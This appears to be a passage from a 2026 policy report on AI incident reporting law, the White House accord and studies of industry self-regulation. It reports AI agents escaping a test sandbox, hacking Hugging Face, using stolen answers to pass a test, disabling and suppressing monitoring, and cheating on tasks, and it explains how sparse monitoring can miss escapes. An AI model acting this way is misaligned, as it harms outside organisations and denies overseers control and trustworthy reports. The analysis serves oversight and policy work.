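The damage appears to have been limited. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. OpenAI said it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. By that account, OpenAI discovered the problem between 16 and 21 July, and most reporting deadlines would have started then.

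### Was it a critical safety incident?

Only California's law was in force, but the nearly identical definitions in New York and Illinois would raise the same questions about a similar breach next year. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the definition's four categories:

1. **Access to model weights.** This counts only if someone is injured or killed. The attack injured nobody, and Hugging Face reported access to datasets and credentials, not to a frontier model's weights.
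2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The models did carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, which is one of the kinds of conduct the law lists. But the harm was far below the required 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
3. **Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but this category also requires an injury or a death.
4. **Deception of the developer.** This category requires no harm, so it is the only one that could cover the breach. It has three conditions, and the event must meet all of them.

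One condition is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The models got past OpenAI's controls and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but a model can get past controls without deceiving anyone. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and that the public accounts in July did not establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Deceiving Hugging Face would not count, because the model must deceive its own developer.

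The deception must also happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so the event arguably meets this condition.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". They consider a breach with no injuries and little financial harm too far from the disasters the law describes. The case for reporting is somewhat stronger than they allow. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. The attack was small, but this condition depends on what an event shows about future risk rather than on how much damage it did.

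KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that developers must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the statute's deception category requires no harm, and the exclusion covers only tests designed to produce the behaviour in question. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to make models subvert controls, but the statute does not expressly say so. KQED may still be right that OpenAI had no duty to report.

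If OpenAI had a duty to report, its deadline fell between 31 July and 5 August, 15 days after discovery. The public can't tell whether the company filed a report, because California keeps these reports confidential. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

California might also have learned of the breach from the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers must send the state. But these summaries cover assessments, not individual incidents, and they would contain little if the developer had done only minimal assessments.

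In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This fits the deception category better, because suppressing an alert is much closer to deceiving a developer than breaking out of a test is. The law would still require evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

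### Does an incident before release count in the EU?

SB 53 makes no exception for unreleased models. The EU AI Act is less clear. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

The exemption can be read broadly, as covering an internal test of an unreleased model whatever the model then does, or narrowly, as no longer applying once the model attacks someone outside the laboratory. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the narrow reading because it says providers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. A recital can guide a court but does not create a duty. The exemption may also matter less for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had previewed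 in June, than for the unreleased model.

Even without the exemption, OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it was a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A cyberattack on a company qualifies only if it leads to one of these. HSF Kramer writes that whether this breach qualified depends on its consequences, some of which were still under investigation in July.

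OpenAI had promised more than this by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident in its own right, at any point in a model's lifecycle, with an initial report due within five days. If OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 16 July, the report was due on 21 July, the day it told the public. The company could argue that a code written to show compliance with Article 55 can't cover events that the Act exempts. That argument might help OpenAI avoid a fine, but if the company did not report, it still broke its promise.

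The clearest reporting duties applied to the victim, Hugging Face. HSF Kramer explains that under EU and UK data protection law, a company must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, even if the attacker was an AI agent. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customer data. If it had, Hugging Face could have faced this deadline, while OpenAI might not have had to report the attack at all.

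### What the voluntary codes would have required

None of the purely voluntary codes would have obliged OpenAI to announce the breach. In the 2023 White House commitments, the company promised to tell governments and other companies about risks and attempts to get around safeguards. They might well want to know about an escape from a test environment. But a private conversation with officials, at any time, would probably have been enough to keep the promise.

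The G7 code does not specify who should receive incident reports, and a company could keep its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework without mentioning any incident. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its own policy did not require it to notify anyone outside the company either.

| Rule | Did it apply to OpenAI in July 2026? | Did it require a report of the breach? | First report due |
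|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Arguable | 15 days after discovery |
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force | Arguable for a similar breach in 2027 | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but not yet enforceable | Uncertain | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as a signatory | Probably, unless the research exemption applies | 5 days after becoming aware |
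| White House commitments | Yes, as a signatory | Not specifically | No deadline |
| G7 code | Yes, as voluntary guidance | No | No deadline |
| Seoul commitments | Yes, as a signatory | No | No deadline |

### What OpenAI disclosed anyway

OpenAI's voluntary account was more detailed than a report under SB 53 would have needed to be. Arnold and Llerena write that the existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. But the first statement, on 21 July, was preliminary. Outsiders could not judge how hard it had been to escape the test environment, how closely the tested models resembled the public ones, or whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

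In late August OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike advised on the work, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, took part as third-party investigators. Their involvement makes the report more credible than a company's unaided account. But OpenAI chose to involve them, and another developer could have investigated alone.

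By then, several states were also asking OpenAI for answers, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Two days before MLex reported on the technical report, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

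Disclosure was slower in another episode, in which OpenAI's agents misused a wiki. The misuse became public only in September, after outsiders had reconstructed what the agents did. This episode is a better test of voluntary disclosure because in the Hugging Face case the victim had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had much less to gain from silence once it knew the cause.

OpenAI has since begun publishing reports about its models' misbehaviour, and Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Developers that have disclosed nothing may still have had incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

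### California's investigation and lawsuit

California had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico story, reported that OpenAI had made binding security commitments to Bonta in 2025, when the state cleared the company's restructuring. The commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Such an agreement is another way to make a company's promise enforceable without a new law.

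California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In its lawsuit of 16 November, the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

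The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and not SB 53:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.
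- **Public nuisance law** lets the state act against conduct that endangers or obstructs the public. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet.

The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what the company promised with what it did. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The nuisance claim relies more on harm that has not happened, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals.

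These laws also allow remedies beyond SB 53's fines. Bonta wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and wants the company to give up profits from the practices in question. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other laws prohibit. For instance, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which SB 53 prohibits if those policies are part of the company's published framework.

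The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure does not show how serious the others were, but it suggests that the public was far from fully informed about such incidents, despite SB 53 and voluntary disclosure.

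OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to its technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General's office. The company has a point about incentives, since the state built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures and would have found it harder to sue a competitor that had published nothing.

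### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August, before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Under its proposal, companies would have to monitor new models while training and testing them, so that they would notice if a model hacked into a computer or got hold of confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules at every stage of development. The company described its support for the law as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

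This was a change of position, because OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) urged California not to duplicate the EU's requirements and warned that start-ups often couldn't absorb compliance costs that large firms could.

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could now protect OpenAI from competition for the same reason. OpenAI has already paid for much of the monitoring it wants the law to require, at what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research", and smaller competitors would have to catch up. Kimura also accepted that the safeguards may be necessary, and a company can want a rule both because it is good policy and because it burdens competitors.

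Legislators could address the objection about smaller companies by applying the new duties only above SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers. The duties would then mostly affect OpenAI's large competitors, which can afford them. A more serious problem is that developers could discover many more escapes through monitoring and still not have to report them, unless California also widened its definition of a critical safety incident.

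### Should companies report near misses?

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would base reporting duties on what officials could learn from an event, so they would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as cyberattacks, and safeguard failures. They also want more information about models that only a developer's own staff use, because these are often more capable than public models and may have fewer safeguards.

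The breach is strong evidence for both changes. Under the current definition, a company has to decide whether a model deceived it and whether the event increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report, but officials may need a report to answer those same questions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was strong but the work was not finished, because AI keeps changing.

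The main difficulty is the number of possible reports. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and few officials would want a separate report on every attempt. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and for some others a short notice followed by a full account once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also give an agency limited power to update the list of reportable events as it learns which ones matter.

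A simpler trigger would be a model gaining unauthorised access to a system its developer doesn't control. If a model at Halden, the invented developer, escaped from its test environment but staff stopped it before it reached anyone else's computer, Halden could include the escape in its next quarterly summary. If the model entered another company's network, Halden would have to notify the state within days, without first deciding whether the model had deceived anyone. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have met this test. The agents' disabling of OpenAI's monitoring would not, so the law would need a separate provision for such cases.

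Wider duties could also discourage companies from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report begins only when a company assesses risks, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They propose minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form. Legislators would probably also need to require monitoring, as OpenAI proposed, because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed it.

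## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising President Trump that they would monitor their models and let outsiders check the monitoring. They signed it ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The accord's name follows an order Trump signed the same day, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

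Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the accord provides for outside audits. But it is a single page plus signatures, sets no deadlines, and lets companies keep the auditors' findings private.

### The four layers

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the document, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", clause by clause. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

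1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as it wants, during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
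3. **An outside check.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The promise about hacking is the firmest of these because it concerns a result, so another attack like the one on Hugging Face would break it however good the company's procedures were. Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents of this kind. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems.

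The board committee addresses a different failure, executives ignoring internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that also went to independent directors, though how much harder depends on the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so directors can hardly keep their seats against his wishes.

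### What "as intended" leaves to the company

The auditor checks whether the controls do what the company designed them to do. Suppose Halden, the invented developer, tests a model's hacking skills in 400 sessions and designs its monitoring to review one session in every 100. If the model escapes onto the internet in one of those sessions, Halden has a 1% chance of reviewing that session. If Halden misses the escape, an auditor could still truthfully tell the board that the monitoring worked as designed.

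A stricter auditor might object to the design of Halden's controls, but the accord does not require Halden to hire one. Illinois's audits will have the same weakness, but a developer there must at least publish the framework it is judged against, while a signatory to the accord can keep the design of its controls private.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company have its model tested instead of having its conduct audited. The accord does not specify how often either must happen, what the outsider may see, or what makes the outsider independent. It names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out.

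The results go to the board. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the basic idea was to give Americans and customers confidence that the technology works as the companies intend. It is hard to see how the public would gain that confidence if a company need not publish even a summary of the results.

### Nothing on vulnerability reports, incidents or bias

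The accord has no clause on outsiders who find flaws. Its signatories do not promise a reporting channel, a bounty or a safe harbour, though they would presumably have to fix a flaw that their own controls or auditors found.

The accord has no incident reporting requirement either. If a signatory's model broke into a hospital's network, the company would have to fix the cause but would not have to tell the hospital, the government or the public. The omission is strange, because the accord was written after a summer of such break-ins, several of which became public only because a company chose to disclose them.

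None of the four layers covers bias, so Larkfield's age gap would not come up in any of them. A White House fact sheet from June, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does list a 2025 order on bias, which stops the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". But that order concerns a model's political slant and would not affect an employer's shortlists.

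### How it compares with the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 in the end | 6 |
| Outside check | Red-teaming of major new models by independent experts | Auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | Nothing |
| Public reports | On each major new model | Nothing |
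| Bias | Testing, reporting and research | Nothing |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| If a law follows | Commitments last until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Companies are committed whether or not a law requires it |

All six signatories except xAI had also accepted the 2023 commitments. Nobody has withdrawn those commitments, so on paper the five companies are still committed to offering outsiders a bounty and reporting to the public. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

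Wang and colleagues, who scored the 2023 signatories, recommended that commitments be precise, targeted and publicly verifiable, but the accord does not fully meet any of these criteria.

The accord comes closest on precision, because three of the four layers are bodies whose existence can be checked. A journalist can ask Meta which directors sit on its committee and who its auditor is. The accord is much vaguer about what these bodies must achieve. The promise to "empower" an internal team is no easier to check than the similar one from 2023.

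The accord targets a small group of companies that have frontier models or, in Nvidia's case, make the chips used to train them. But all six have identical duties. Nvidia might reasonably have promised something about its chips or customers, which matter far more to the risks than the models it trains itself.

The accord fails on verification. The researchers wanted each signatory to publish a report six months after signing, which would be 29 March 2027, but no such report is due.

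### Government access before release

The accord followed an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which the government can examine a model before the public gets it. Participation is voluntary. Put together from several law and lobbying firms' accounts, the process would work like this for Halden:

1. **Halden tests its model against classified benchmarks** of cyber ability, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). A capable enough model counts as a "covered frontier model".
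2. **The government gets access for up to 30 days.** BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.
3. **Other trusted partners get early access**, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. **Halden releases the model to the public.**

If Halden offered access on 1 March and the government used all 30 days, the partners would receive the model on 31 March and everyone else later. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release dates should allow for this delay.

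The company does not choose or pay the government testers, which gives them an advantage over the accord's auditors. But the benchmarks are classified and concern cyber ability, so the public will learn little from the results. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or approval, and a company can release its model whatever the testers think of it.

Two other parts of the order are less relevant to AI flaws and incidents than they sound. The order sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities at scale, but this appears to cover flaws in ordinary software, not a chatbot's unsafe answers. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but in the Hugging Face attack nobody had told the models to break in.

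Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to O'Brien (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported.

### The task force and the gap in incident reporting

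On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

A federal body of this kind could fill the accord's largest gap by collecting incident reports. But the accord does not provide what the body would need to be useful: a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline and some way of dealing with companies that do not report. A purely voluntary channel probably would not be equivalent enough to replace the reporting duties in California and New York. With an intelligence official in charge, much of what companies reported might also stay secret.

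### What a self-regulator could add

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. These meetings could develop into an industry standards body. The obvious model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

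FINRA has powers that no code of conduct gives anyone. It can demand a firm's records, make its staff testify, fine it and expel it. Most firms that deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, so expulsion is a serious threat, and a firm that dislikes a rule can't resign and carry on trading. The Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, which limits how far the industry can go easy on itself or treat a small competitor unfairly.

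An AI body that the six companies set up among themselves would hold meetings and set standards, but it would not have these powers. It could usefully write much better audit criteria than "as intended", and it might also accredit auditors, as Brundage and colleagues proposed. But if it tried to discipline Meta, Meta could leave. To give it FINRA's power over its members, Congress would have to make membership a condition of doing business, and the arrangement would then no longer be voluntary.

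### The first two months

The accord has no start date, so a company that had not appointed an auditor by early December had not missed a deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI already had some outside checks in their frameworks. In June, the Future of Life Institute described no such checks at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so if those three appoint auditors, it will be partly because of the accord.

In early October, during its first weeks as a signatory, OpenAI disclosed that agents had disabled internal monitoring, the kind of failure the first two layers are meant to catch. The accord does not help with the dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that month, because it does not specify what staff may tell an evaluator such as METR.

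### The case for voluntary terms

The administration's main argument is that regulation would slow American companies down in a race they are winning. Vance said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Voluntary terms are also quick to agree on. Six rivals with very different views of the danger accepted the same text, while Congress remains at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

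Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That difficulty is a poor defence of this accord, because its third layer depends on outsiders getting into the models.

Critics reply that the companies do not bear the consequences of their mistakes. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants "robust legal liability", regulation and a change to the competitive race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

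Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called the accord a start, but Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord could delay a law by giving legislators a reason to think the problem is already being dealt with.

### Does a threat stand behind the accord?

Companies can still keep a promise that carries no penalty if they expect breaking it to lead to something worse. This works only if the threat is credible and breaking the promise is what triggers it.

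The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Trump opposes a federal law that would do so.

The threat of executive action is credible. In June, the government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, so developers have a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington and to offer early access when officials ask. But the government imposed those controls in response to a security finding, not a broken commitment. A company that quietly failed to hire an auditor would have little to fear from the same officials, who might not know about it.

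The states and the courts are a better prospect for enforcement. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on comparing the company's public assurances with its conduct, and prosecutors could also quote the assurances in the accord. The clause on hacking would be the most useful because a break-in is easy to prove. If a signatory copied the four layers into its published safety framework, SB 53 would legally require it to follow them.

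Private legal claims are growing too. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that sells shares to the public also takes a legal risk if it falsely tells investors that an outside auditor checks its controls.

Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers about what they do.

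## Studies of whether codes change conduct

Researchers have found little sign that a code reduces harm to outsiders when its members set their own targets and grade their own progress. They studied codes other than the White House accord, mostly outside AI, to test whether companies behave better because they signed, as the accord's supporters expect.

### What a study has to rule out

Suppose ten AI developers sign a code and then fix 80% of the flaws that outsiders report to them, while ten others that didn't sign fix 50%. The code seems to have added 30 percentage points. But if the signatories were already fixing 75% the year before, and the others 45%, both groups improved by five points and the code probably had no effect:

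(80 − 75) − (50 − 45) = 0

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the code. That assumption would be wrong if, for instance, companies tended to sign just after hiring a security team, because the new staff would have improved the figures anyway.

A simple comparison can also make a useful code look harmful, because companies with poor records may join it to look respectable.

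Timing can also make a code's effect hard to measure. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. A code that follows a disaster may get credit for precautions that companies would have taken anyway. The accord has this problem because it came after a summer of break-ins by AI models.

The scores of the 16 White House signatories had no baseline or comparison group, so they can't show whether signing made a difference. Researchers could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which companies must follow a code, but companies are unlikely to agree to that. Random assignment is much easier with individuals.

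### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants had to imagine they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer.

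The researchers randomly divided 168 participants into two groups. One group of 78 read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The table shows the answers to two scenarios, one based on a Waymo engineer who took home self-driving car code and the other on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.

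| Choice | Participants | Saw the code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay late at work instead of taking data home | Students | 27 of 29 (93%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
| | Professionals | 41 of 49 (84%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Build software that evades a test | Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| | Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

A news story may have influenced the students more than the code did. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may differ from the rest in other ways.

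The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough calculation suggests that, on a question that divides people evenly, comparing the two groups of professionals would reliably detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who did not, but even this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 11 comparisons. The control group had also heard about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics.

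Experiments on whether codes change conduct have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues found no significant effect, and neither did the 1998 study of business students on which they modelled their experiment. But they cite six other experiments in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

These findings are about what people say they would do after reading a code, which is different from working at a company that has signed one. An engineer at Halden, the invented developer, might never read the EU code but would still have to help write the Model Report, because Halden promised the AI Office one. The experiment is more relevant to a code that relies on stating good values, as the "morally binding" accord largely does.

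### Responsible Care

After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, including one on reducing pollution. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

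In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 American plants from 1987 to 1996. The study was possible because federal law required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

In this study, companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because that method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it made pollution worse.

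Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over those years, and the association could easily have credited its code. A possible defence of the programme is that it also put pressure on companies outside it. King and Lenox found that non-members began to improve faster after it started, while members continued at about their earlier pace. If the programme caused that, comparing the two groups would understate its benefits, but it would still have done little to speed up improvement among its own members.

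Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution? Responsible Care in the chemical industry*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. For comparison, pollution across all the plants in the study fell by 4% a year.

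To separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that affect a company's decision to join but not the pollution of the plant being studied. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey at the Louisiana plant. The researchers ran statistical tests for such problems, but these can't rule them out completely.

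Members seem to have benefited even though their pollution did not improve. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also had fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. The European Commission has told AI developers that those who refuse its code may receive more requests for information. These findings are a warning for the Commission, because signing a code is a poor reason to check a company less unless signatories behave better.

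The record on accidents is more favourable. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, cite a study that found significantly fewer accidents among members between 1988 and 2001. However, their own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no significant reduction, so the benefit may have been limited to the early years. They suggest that companies have their own reasons to follow safety rules. An explosion damages the company's property and injures its staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the company.

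### When outside certification became compulsory

Critics of Responsible Care blamed its lack of outside checks, so from 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Researchers could then compare members with non-members before and after the change.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

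These results do not show that audits are useless. The auditors certified the companies' management practices, and a well-managed company can still aim for an easy target. Illinois's AI audits will have the same weakness. By 2002, government regulation had also come to require much of what the programme asked for, so certification had less to add.

### ISO 14001

The evidence for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. To be certified, a site must review its environmental practices, put a plan into effect, assign responsibilities and prepare to correct problems. Sites can declare their own compliance, but the standard's publisher strongly encourages outside audits. In the early 2000s, setting up the system and getting an outside audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site.

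*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. It concluded that certified facilities complied better with government rules than they would have without joining. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the rest. Both studies took account of facilities' past records and tried to correct for differences between facilities that join and those that don't.

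Potoski and Prakash suggest that auditors deter deliberate violations and that better management prevents accidental ones, but they had no direct evidence for either explanation. Responsible Care is a reason for caution, because certification made no measurable difference on average even though members could choose a certificate that combined the programme with ISO 14001.

One possible reason for the different results is that many sites chose ISO 14001, while the chemical association imposed certification on all its members. Sites with committed managers may have been more likely to choose ISO 14001, and statistical controls may not fully account for that. Another possible reason is that customers cared about ISO 14001. Ford required its suppliers to have it, so a supplier that lost its certificate risked losing Ford's business. Governments would create similar pressure if they required audits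 when buying AI systems, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

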